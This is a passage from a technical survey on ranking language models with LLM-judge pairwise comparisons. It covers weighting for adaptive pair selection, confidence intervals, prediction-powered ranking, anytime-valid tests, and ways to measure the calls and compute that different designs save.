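4. Fit the scores, weighting each verdict by the inverse of its probability.
5. Compute intervals that hold even if the Bradley-Terry model fits badly.

The weighting also counteracts the exaggerated spread that follows a lucky start, because it gives large weights to the rare comparisons between the lucky group and the rest. However, it makes the scores noisier.

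### Choosing the target

Sargent and colleagues target the scores that fit best when every pair is weighted equally. Chiang and colleagues chose the same target as the default for Chatbot Arena.

The scores also depend on how "best-fitting" is defined. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts each pair's win rate into log-odds and finds the scores whose differences match those log-odds most closely by least squares. In the three-model example, this gives B a lead of 0.33 instead of 0.146. The order is the same, but anyone who publishes the gaps should say which fit they used.

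If the target is each model's average win rate, the random-opponent method of Shan and colleagues needs no weights. It picks a model, then a random opponent, and counts the verdict only towards the first model. A plain average therefore estimates that model's win rate however often the program picks it. But to guarantee the final answer with 20 models, one criterion and a 5% chance of error, the default settings require about 21,700 comparisons per remaining model before the algorithm can act on a gap of just over six percentage points.

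### Keeping a minimum probability for every pair

Suppose there are M pairs, and the adaptive rule would choose pair a with probability ρ(a). To guarantee a minimum probability, often called an exploration floor, the program draws from

$$\pi(a) = \pi_{\min} + (1 - M\pi_{\min})\,\rho(a)$$

This is equivalent to choosing a pair uniformly at random in a share ε = Mπ_min of the rounds and following the adaptive rule in the rest. Ten models form 45 pairs, so with ε = 10% the floor π_min is 0.0022. If the adaptive rule picks evenly among the ten pairs formed by the current top five models, each of those pairs has a probability of 0.09 + 0.0022 ≈ 0.092. In 10,000 comparisons, each of those ten pairs comes up about 920 times and each other pair about 22 times.

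For a favoured pair, the program should log 0.092, the pair's total probability under the mixture, even if the uniform part produced the pair. If the program picks one model first and then an opponent, it has to add the probabilities of picking the two models in either order. It should calculate and log the total before the call, along with the other fields, because the next verdict will change the selection rule.

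Weighting can make the scores less precise, but a larger ε limits this loss. Each pair is at least ε times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, so the variance of the scores is at most 1/ε times as large as with a uniform design. This limit is ten times as large for ε = 10% and twice as large for ε = 50%.

The minimum helps less with 100 answers to one question. In a run of 1,000 comparisons with ε = 10%, only about 100 pairs come from the uniform part, and their weights are so large that they would dominate the fit. Using ε = 50% is safer, and a plain random design needs no weights. If the draw selects a pair the judge has already compared, the program can reuse the stored verdict. This keeps the logged probabilities correct, but the result describes only this judge's verdicts on these answers.

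### Weighting the verdicts

Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each verdict's term in the log-likelihood by 1/π. The fitted scores then satisfy

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{\pi_t}\,(y_t - p_t)\,x_t = 0$$

where y is the verdict, p is the predicted chance of a win, and x marks the two items with +1 and −1, as before.

A verdict on a pair drawn with probability 0.4 gets a weight of 2.5, and one on a pair drawn with probability 0.02 gets a weight of 50. In 10,000 rounds, the first pair comes up about 4,000 times and the second about 200 times, so both have a total weight of about 10,000 and count equally. But one fluke verdict on the rare pair moves the fit as much as 20 on the common pair. If the items in each pair are evenly matched, the standard error of the win rate is 0.8 percentage points for the common pair and 3.5 for the rare one.

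The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{20{,}000^2}{4{,}000 \times 2.5^2 + 200 \times 50^2} \approx 760$$

These 4,200 weighted verdicts carry about as much information as 760 equally weighted ones. If the program had drawn each pair with probability 0.21, all 4,200 would have counted fully.

In the three-model example, the team that compared A and B most often could have drawn its pairs with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives weights of 1.25, 10 and 10. The weighted fit puts B ahead by 0.146, as the other team found, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.21.

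Chiang and colleagues weight the votes in the same way when they fit Chatbot Arena's scores and when they estimate its table of win rates. For each pair a, they calculate

$$\hat\theta(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,A_t = a} \frac{H_t}{P_t(a)}$$

where T is the total number of votes on all pairs, Pₜ(a) is the probability of drawing pair a, and Hₜ is 1 if the model whose win rate we want won the vote and 0 otherwise. This estimate is right on average, even if earlier votes influenced the probabilities.

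The estimate for a single pair can be very noisy. With T = 1,000 votes and a 0.02 probability of choosing the pair, each win adds 50/1,000 = 0.05. If the pair comes up 20 times and the model wins 12, its estimated win rate is 60%. If the pair comes up 25 times and the model wins 15, the estimate rises to 75%, even though the model still won 60% of the votes. Dividing the weighted wins by the pair's total weight instead of by T removes this noise, but adds a small bias when earlier results affect how often the pair comes up.

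### Intervals for a model that doesn't fit

The usual Bradley-Terry interval assumes that the model is correct and that every verdict has the same weight. The "sandwich" estimate assumes neither:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat s) \approx H^{-1}\left(\sum_t w_t^2\,(y_t - p_t)^2\, x_t x_t^{\mathsf T}\right)H^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_t w_t\, p_t(1-p_t)\, x_t x_t^{\mathsf T}$$

As before, one score must be fixed so that H has an inverse. The middle factor measures how far the verdicts were from the predictions, so a poor fit or a few very large weights widen the interval.

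Standard software often treats weights as counts. In the three-model example, the weights add up to 30,000, so such software would treat 10,000 verdicts as 30,000 and report an interval of 0.11 to 0.18, about half as wide as the correct one. Chiang and colleagues also tried a bootstrap, which refits the scores to resampled votes, but chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples.

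If the judge compares several pairs of models on the same prompt, the errors in those comparisons may be related, since an odd prompt can affect all of them. In that case, the analyst should add up the weighted residuals for each prompt and then square each sum.

Statements about ranks need wider intervals because they involve many gaps between models at once. With ten equally well-measured models, a 95% guarantee for all 45 gaps uses about 3.2 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly below it. The ranking formula from Chiang and colleagues reports only the best possible rank, so several models can share first place without being equally good.

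### When a sort chose the pairs

Logging selection probabilities does not help with a deterministic sort. At each step, one pair has a probability of 1 and all the others have 0, and weighting cannot account for a pair that had no chance of selection.

Shuffling the starting order makes the result less dependent on the list's original order, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the chance of comparing two items still depends on their unknown ranks. Quicksort with random pivots does better in its first step, where every pair has the same chance of being compared (2% for 100 items). After that, the sort never compares two items that a pivot has put in different groups.

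If the program sorts the list several times, as Maystre and Grossglauser recommend, the analyst can therefore set aside the first step of each sort as an equal-probability sample. Seven sorts of 100 items give 693 such comparisons. Each involves one of seven pivots, so together they are less informative than 693 separately drawn pairs.

A separate random sample is a simpler check and works with any algorithm. After the sort, the judge compares 200 randomly drawn pairs, and the developer counts how often the verdict contradicts the ranking. If this happens on 12% of the pairs, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. The same sample can test whether fitted scores are too far apart, provided it wasn't part of the fit. The analyst keeps the scores fixed and estimates a single number k:

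$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A k near 1 means the spread is about right, and a k of 0.5 means the gaps are about twice as large as they should be. For the adaptively marked English essays in the previous section, where the standard deviation was 4.65 instead of about 1.5, k would have been roughly a third.

### Adding predictions from a cheaper judge

Sargent and colleagues built the weighted fit into a method called PP-Rank (prediction-powered ranking), which combines a small number of costly verdicts with many cheap ones. In their work, the costly verdicts are human votes and the cheap ones are an LLM judge's predictions.

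Suppose the LLM judge predicts that model A beats model B 70% of the time on 30,000 prompts that nobody has rated. On another 1,000 prompts, people prefer A 58% of the time, while the judge predicts 66%. The judge overrates A by 8 points there, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. This estimate is more precise than one from the human votes alone if the judge's predictions follow the votes closely, because the difference between prediction and vote then varies less from prompt to prompt than the votes do.

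PP-Rank applies this correction to all pairs at once. With N unrated prompts and T votes, the scores solve

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a \lambda_a\, g(a, f_{a,i}) \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\pi_t}\Big[g(a_t, y_t) - \lambda_{a_t}\, g(a_t, f_t)\Big] = 0$$

For Bradley-Terry scores, g(a, y) = (y − pₐ)xₐ, the same term as in the weighted fit. Here y is a vote, f is the judge's prediction, and λₐ sets how much the fit relies on the judge for pair a. The first sum uses the judge's predictions for every pair on the unrated prompts. The second sum corrects those predictions using the votes, weighted to account for how the program chose the pairs. If every λ is zero, the fit uses only the votes.

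The method estimates the λ values that minimise the total variance of the scores. A useless judge gets values near zero, so in large samples adding the judge never increases that variance. The earlier *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) also combined human comparisons with those of a strong LLM, but did not correct for adaptive selection.

### The conditions, and why sampling must continue

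The guarantee requires the prompts to be independent draws from one fixed source. The program must choose each pair before it knows the verdict, and no model may beat another every time. The selection rule must also keep every pair's probability of being chosen above a fixed positive minimum, and these probabilities must approach fixed values as votes accumulate.

An ordinary adaptive rule can break the last condition. If the rule favours the current top five and two models are tied for fifth place, it may keep switching between them. One way to avoid this is to set the probabilities after a first batch, hold them fixed from then on, and analyse only the later verdicts, which come from a fixed design.

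Sargent and colleagues prove that the minimum probability is essential when votes are noisy. If a pair's probability fades to zero, an estimate of its win rate can still approach the truth, but no well-behaved estimate can do so at the usual speed, with the error shrinking in proportion to 1/√T. Suppose the probability in round t is 1/√t. The pair comes up about 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 2,000 times in the first million, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce its standard error by a factor of only 3.2, instead of ten. An LLM judge can't make up for the missing votes, because its error on that pair can only be measured with votes on that pair.

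If a dueling bandit kept choosing a share of its pairs at random, its records would support ratings for all the items, but it would make more comparisons between weak items.

### What the experiments found

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models whose answers to about 64,000 prompts were already available. Each run had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts with only LLM predictions, which were averaged over ten judges. The votes came from a reward model, a program trained to score answers, instead of from people.

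The first experiment aimed to certify the best model, which required intervals that placed it first and ruled out the other nine. The adaptive rule used 90% of its votes on pairs that included a model not yet confirmed as the best or ruled out.

| Pairs chosen by | Scores fitted to | Runs that certified the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Weighted votes | 38% |
| Adaptive rule | Weighted votes | 52% |
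| Adaptive rule | Weighted votes and judge predictions | 74% |

The low-compute predictions added 22 points, more than the 14 from choosing the pairs adaptively. The adaptive rule was designed for this one question, so the result doesn't show that the rule would improve every model's score.

Another experiment checked how often the intervals contained the true gap between two models. The table shows the results for 90% intervals and the worst of the 45 gaps. Every selection rule chose a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time. PPI++, a standard method for adding predictions, ignores unequal selection probabilities.

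| Selection rule | Votes, unweighted | Votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Leading models more often | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

With the two most adaptive rules, the unweighted interval missed the true gap in at least half the runs. Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule did little harm because it spreads votes almost evenly over the pairs. PPI++ did even worse than unweighted votes, probably because its predictions cover all pairs equally while its corrections come mostly from the pairs the selection rule favours, so the judge's bias doesn't cancel.

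With the top-five rule, PP-Rank had 36% lower squared error than weighted votes alone, roughly the reduction that 56% more votes would give. It recovered the exact order of the ten models in only 36% of runs, compared with 29% for votes alone.

A better judge also lets the developer lower the minimum probability without losing precision, which saves money when some models are expensive to run. In a simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank cut the cost by 53% with a perfect judge. The saving was 41% when the correlation between the judge's predictions and the true preferences was 0.95, 14% when it was 0.71 and 2% when it was 0.32.

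These results need confirmation with real votes, since a reward model and an LLM judge may agree more than a person and an LLM judge do. A developer who collects no human votes could use a strong judge as the costly source and a weak one as the cheap source. Sargent and colleagues didn't test this, and the intervals would describe the strong judge's preferences, including its biases. Comparing 45 pairs of models on 30,000 prompts takes 1.35 million predictions, so the weak judge should score each of the 300,000 answers once and derive the predictions from the scores, as Sargent and colleagues did.

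### Why stopping at a clear result inflates errors

PP-Rank's guarantee applies when the number of votes is set in advance, but developers often check the ranking as results arrive, stop when the order looks settled, and continue when two models are close. Each check is another chance for random variation to show a false gap, and developers tend to stop just when one appears.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect of repeated checking with six equally accurate models that answered 2,000 simulated questions. They calculated rank intervals that should be wrong at most 5% of the time. With one planned check at the end, two standard methods produced a false claim in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. With 200 checks along the way, they produced at least one false claim in 30% and 51% of runs. When the models differed slightly in accuracy, with smallest gaps of 0.4 percentage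 points, these rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of comparisons in advance and calculate the intervals once. Someone who wants the option of stopping early can plan a few checks and divide the allowed error among them. With four checks, for instance, using 98.75% intervals at each keeps the total chance of error within about 5%.

### Rankings that allow checking at any time

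Anytime-valid methods let a developer check the result after every verdict. They work like a betting game. To test whether A beats B more than half the time, the developer tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a quarter of their current money on A in every comparison of the two. A win multiplies the money by 1.25 and a loss by 0.75. If A is no better than B, the game is fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore declare A better as soon as the money reaches that amount. If A wins 70% of the time, this takes about 43 comparisons.

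SERPANT, a method from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, uses tests of this kind to rank models from adaptively chosen pairs. Each pair has its own tests, and a bet is fair however the program chose the pair, so the method needs no inverse-probability weights. It selects pairs through a tournament based on earlier results and can also identify the top k models.

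Testing many pairs raises the threshold. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the allowed error equally over all ordered pairs. With 20 models there are 380 ordered pairs, so the money has to reach 7,600 units, which takes about 128 comparisons at a 70% win rate. If A wins only 55% of the time, a gambler who always stakes a quarter of their money will tend to lose it and may never reach the threshold. A gambler who stakes a tenth needs about 1,800 comparisons to reach 7,600 units. Khosravi and Huo avoid having to guess the right stake by averaging the money of five gamblers, whose stakes range from 3% to 50%.

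These tests use only direct matches between two models, so they may favour a different model from the one a Bradley-Terry fit ranks first. In the three-model example, they would eventually place A above B, because A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. They also need a new prompt for each comparison. If a deterministic judge saw the same two answers 14 times, it would repeat the same verdict each time, and the money would pass 20 units on the evidence of one comparison.

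Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences apply to benchmarks that score every model on the same questions, not to pairwise comparisons. The method starts with every possible order of the models, including ties. After each question, it updates the bets and eliminates any order that the evidence contradicts strongly enough. It reports only what holds in every remaining order. In the test with six equal models and 200 checks, it made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

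The method can also stop testing a model once its position is clear enough. On MMLU, it used 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three. When only the 20 strongest models were included, it needed 31% of their full evaluation, because a larger share of them were close to third place.

An LLM judge could supply suitable scores by comparing every model's answer with a single baseline's answer on each prompt. Each verdict would give one model a score of 0 or 1 on one prompt. The prompts have to come in random order, and the program can't use earlier results to choose the next one. The final ranking would still depend on the baseline.

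Adaptive selection doesn't always improve anytime-valid estimates. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that uniform sampling of test questions sometimes did better than adaptive rules on synthetic data.

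## Testing how many calls a design saves

A published saving depends on the judge, the items, the baseline and the unit used to measure it. A design that halved the number of calls in one test may save nothing on a different ranking job. Before choosing a design, a developer can run a small test to check whether it saves calls on their own job.

### Replaying designs on stored verdicts

In a replay test, the judge compares every pair in a small set, and a program then runs each design on the stored answers:

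1. Pick a set of typical items. Forty items form 780 pairs.
2. Have the judge compare every pair in both orders, and store the 1,560 answers separately.
3. Write a function that returns the stored answer whenever a design asks about a pair, and adds one to that design's count of calls.
4. Run each design from several hundred random starting orders, and save its current ranking every 20 calls or so.
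5. Plot the average ranking quality against the number of calls, with a band that covers most of the runs.

On a plot of ranking quality against number of calls, the saving is the horizontal distance between two designs' curves. If one design reaches a Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the full ranking after 300 calls and another after 400, the first saves 25% at that level of quality. The saving may differ at other levels because the curves can cross. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways of choosing preference pairs to train a reward model. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while selection of the most uncertain pairs started slowly and caught up.

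The measure of quality should match the goal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels over 5,000 prompts. When it picked the best of four replies, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring over random ones. The overall correlation came largely from differences between prompts, and the correlation within a prompt was only 0.27. Someone who needs a single winner should therefore plot the quality of the chosen item instead of a correlation over the whole list.

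Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, used a replay test to plan a system that writes many solutions to a programming problem and has an LLM judge choose one. They generated 40 solutions to each of ten hard problems and stored the verdicts on all 780 pairs. They then replayed random pairings 500 times per setting and checked whether the top-ranked solution was correct. With a budget of 120 calls for writing and judging combined, the best plan was to write 20 solutions and compare each with ten others. When the budget doubled, the best number of solutions rose by about 50%. The 500 trials average out the luck of the pairings, but the result comes from ten problems.

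If the reference is the judge's own full ranking, a design's ranking will partly agree with it automatically, because the two share verdicts. If the judge flipped a coin for every pair, win rates from a random half of the pairs would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with win rates from all pairs, although neither would measure quality. A second full set of verdicts is a fairer reference if the judge's verdicts vary between runs. A nearly deterministic judge would mostly repeat its verdicts, so a fair reference has to come from another source, such as test results or human verdicts.

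### What replay misses

Replaying stored verdicts understates how much results vary between runs, because a live judge can change its verdict when it sees the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 7.9% even at temperature 0, and 50% on one question. Replay also can't test a design that repeats a pair to confirm the verdict. Storing several answers for each pair and order, then drawing one at random for each request, fixes both problems. Simulating verdicts from a fitted Bradley-Terry model has the opposite flaw to replay, because every repeat counts as new evidence.

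Ayyagari, who recommends at least five runs per judge for leaderboards, found that some judges' rankings change much more between runs than others'. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models ten times, the set of top models was the same every time, whatever its size. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. These rankings average over many prompts, so rankings of single answers would probably vary more.

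Replay also returns every answer instantly. To estimate the waiting time, the program should count how many times a design has to wait for results before it can choose the next pairs.

The saving relative to judging all pairs also grows with the number of items. Ten comparisons per item save 74% for 40 items, 90% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. Ranking quality at a fixed percentage of pairs also changes with the number of items. *Can LLMs Rank?* judged all 435 pairs among 30 items and found that rankings became steadily more self-consistent as the number of items grew. Sampling 40% of the pairs gives each item about 12 comparisons in a set of 30, but about 120 in a set of 300.

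A random sample can also be too easy. If 40 items come from a list of 1,000, neighbours in the sample are about 25 places apart in the full list, so the judge can tell them apart more easily. Adding a second test set of items that a rough ranking places close together helps. Running the test with 20, 40 and 80 items shows how the number of calls grows.

### How the baseline changes the percentage

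Suppose a design ranks 100 items with 600 comparisons, one call each, and every baseline in the table ranks them equally well. The figure of 800 random pairs is made up for this example.

| Baseline | Calls | Saving with 600 calls |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, both orders | 9,900 | 94% |
| All pairs, one order | 4,950 | 88% |
| Random pairs with the same Bradley-Terry fit | 800 | 25% |
| Merge sort | At most 573 | None |

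Only the 25% measures the benefit of choosing pairs well. The random pairs need to be fitted with the same model as the design's pairs. Otherwise, an improvement that came from the model will look like a benefit of the selection rule.

*SABER-Math* compares a Swiss schedule with a random baseline. The schedule makes 1,500 of the 11,175 possible comparisons among 150 documents, a saving of 87%. Its rankings agreed with human annotators on 78.0% of 200 examples, compared with 75.6% for random pairs over the same number of rounds. That difference is about five examples, so it is weak evidence for the Swiss schedule. It also doesn't show how many calls the schedule saves over random pairing, because that depends on how many extra random pairs would have closed the gap.

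Random selection is also a strong baseline in related fields. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares it with an active rule for choosing the preference pairs used to train a language model, and finds that random selection is hard to beat when both have the same budget.

### A comparison of 17 ranking algorithms

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly different algorithms correctly rank several AI agents across many tasks. In each round, the algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. The study involves the same problem of deciding what to sample next, though it doesn't use an LLM judge.

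The error measure combines finding the top k of m agents with putting them in order:

$$\text{error} = \alpha\, E_{\text{missing}} + (1-\alpha)\, E_{\text{order}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m-k}{m-1}$$

E_missing is the share of the true top k that the reported top k leaves out. E_order is the share of pairs within the true top k that the ranking puts in the wrong order. With eight agents and k = 3, α is 5/7. A ranking that leaves out one of the true top three but keeps those three in the right relative order has an error of 5/7 × 1/3 = 0.24. Lanctot and colleagues average the error over all rounds, so an algorithm that finds the order early gets a lower average error.

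Eleven of the 17 algorithms draw both the task and the agents at random and differ only in how they turn the results into a ranking. The simplest averages each agent's scores. Another fits Elo ratings to all the results at once, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry fit. Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) chooses ratings to minimise a smoothed count of disagreements with the results.

The other six change what they sample. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit samples agents with high or uncertain average scores more often. Proportional representation can select a representative subset of tasks. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks agents and the other picks tasks on which agents do badly.

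The synthetic data had eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task had its own ranking of the agents, which varied around a true ranking by a small or a larger amount. The real data came from eight players of 57 Atari video games, including a human expert and a program that plays at random. Lanctot and colleagues simulated new scores from each player's published mean and standard deviation. The table shows the average error for the top three over 10,000 rounds.

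| Algorithm | Sampling | Synthetic, similar tasks | Synthetic, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Random | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| UCB bandit | Adaptive choice of agents | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | Random | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| SCO, fitted to all results | Random | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | Adaptive choice of tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
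| Nash averaging | Adaptive choice of both | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 (online version) |

On the synthetic data, random sampling with a plain average was hard to beat. The bandit matched it for the top three when tasks were similar, but had more than three times its error on the full ranking (0.007 against 0.002). Adding eight near-copies of the agents raised the errors, but these two methods still did best. Proportional representation did best when the tasks varied, but its best setting kept all 50 tasks, so Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from how it combines the results. Nash averaging did badly because it concentrated on tasks with low scores, where the rankings can be far from the true one.

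On the Atari data, the eight algorithms with the lowest error for the top three all sampled at random, as did the plain average, which came last. Among algorithms that sampled at random, the error ranged from 0.019 to 0.242, depending only on how they combined the results. Lanctot and colleagues warn against averaging scores across tasks that may not be comparable, and describe Elo as the consistently reliable choice.

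SCO may have won on Atari partly because of the reference ranking. The Atari data has no known true order, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 separate game rankings, and SCO minimises a very similar quantity. The study also provides little evidence about the best adaptive rules, since few of the algorithms it tests are adaptive. They leave uncertainty sampling and rules based on expected error reduction to future work.

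### Agreement with the judge and agreement with people

A design can reproduce a judge's full ranking with few comparisons even when that ranking is poor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, a small model, as a judge of 22 models. With the best anchor, a tenth of the comparisons produced a ranking that agreed with the judge's all-pairs ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.957, with only five of the 231 pairs of models in opposite orders. But the all-pairs ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking at only 0.333, which means about 77 pairs were in opposite orders. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, the all-pairs figure rose to 0.514, or about 21 fewer such pairs. Some of the remaining disagreement may not come from errors by the judge, because the people voted on different prompts.

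The two tests can favour different designs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was a better anchor than Qwen3 32B for reproducing the all-pairs ranking (0.957 against 0.905), but Qwen3 32B was better for matching the human ranking (0.581 against 0.514). Qwen3 32B was the best of 22 anchors on the human ranking, so part of its lead there is probably luck.

Using human verdicts to tell which of two good designs is better takes many examples. In *SABER-Math*, the all-pairs ranking agreed with the annotators on 79.0% of the 200 examples, one point more than the Swiss ranking. The two rankings order only about 6% of all pairs differently, so a random sample of 200 contains about 13 pairs on which they differ. It is more efficient to ask people only about such pairs. If people side with the all-pairs ranking on 60% of them, its overall advantage is 0.06 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1.2 percentage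 points. Human verdicts are also an imperfect reference, as the two annotators agreed on only 75% of the 20 examples that both judged.

### Calls, tokens, money and time

The number of comparisons doesn't show whether the judge saw each pair once or twice, and the number of calls doesn't account for model size or prompt length. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how many arithmetic operations each ranking takes. The table shows its results for reranking 100 documents on TREC DL 2019. A petaFLOP is a million billion operations, and TourRank is the group-stage method described earlier.

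| Method and judge | Calls, as reported | Input tokens per call | PetaFLOPs per query | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Flan-T5-XL | 9,900 | 298 | 6.83 | 71.3 |
| Heapsort, Flan-T5-XL | 242 | 455 | 0.26 | 70.5 |
| Heapsort, Flan-T5-XXL | 239 | 457 | 1.01 | 70.8 |
| Setwise heapsort, Flan-T5-XL | 130 | 322 | 0.10 | 69.3 |
| TourRank, Llama 3.1 8B | 130 | 1,652 | 2.27 | 75.7 |

Setwise heapsort and TourRank make the same number of calls, but TourRank processes five times as much text and, because it also uses a larger model, takes about 24 times as much computation. Switching heapsort to the larger Flan-T5 model hardly changes the number of calls but quadruples the computation, for a gain of 0.3 points.

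The first two rows also seem to count calls differently. Each heapsort call produces ten output tokens and each all-pairs call produces five, which suggests that a heapsort "call" covers both display orders. If so, heapsort would make about 484 calls, and its advantage over all pairs would be about 20-fold instead of 41-fold. Measured by computation, the advantage is 26-fold.

Operations are a fair unit for someone who owns the hardware, but tokens determine the bill for a hosted model, and neither count predicts the waiting time.

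### Random opponents in parallel

OpenDeepThink, the system that Zhou and colleagues planned with a replay test, has to work within a time limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 solutions to a problem and then judges them itself. The program compares each solution with four random others, in random display order, and fits a Bradley-Terry model with a light penalty. It discards the bottom quarter, and the model rewrites the rest using the criticisms it gave as judge. The best quarter also stays in unchanged. After three such cycles, a last round compares each solution with ten others and picks the winner. The number of calls is

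$$20 + 3 \times (40 + 15) + 100 = 285$$

The calls within each stage run in parallel, so the program waits only eight times. At a median of about 200 seconds per call, the whole run takes about 27 minutes.

A knockout could find the best of 20 solutions with 19 calls, instead of the 40 needed to compare each solution with four random opponents. But the knockout takes five rounds, or about 17 minutes, while the 40 calls take a little over three minutes. If all four selection stages used a knockout, the run would take 80 minutes, and the program would still lack a proper ranking for discarding the bottom quarter. These times are optimistic for both designs, because each round has to wait for its slowest call.

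On 64 hard programming problems, a random first attempt was correct 11% of the time, the top-ranked of the first 20 solutions 23%, and the final choice 50%. Four opponents seem too few once the solutions are similar in quality. Accuracy stayed at 42% from the first cycle to the second, then rose to 50% in the last round with ten opponents, though another round of rewriting also contributed to that rise. Zhou and colleagues didn't test an adaptive schedule, so the results suggest that random opponents are workable but don't show that they are the best choice.

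The same procedure did worse on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic fields. The share of correct top choices fell from 58.5% to 54.3% after two cycles. The share rose in mathematics, biology and physics and fell in the humanities and social sciences, although most of these groups had fewer than ten questions. Zhou and colleagues think this happens because repeated selection amplifies the judge's errors where it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.
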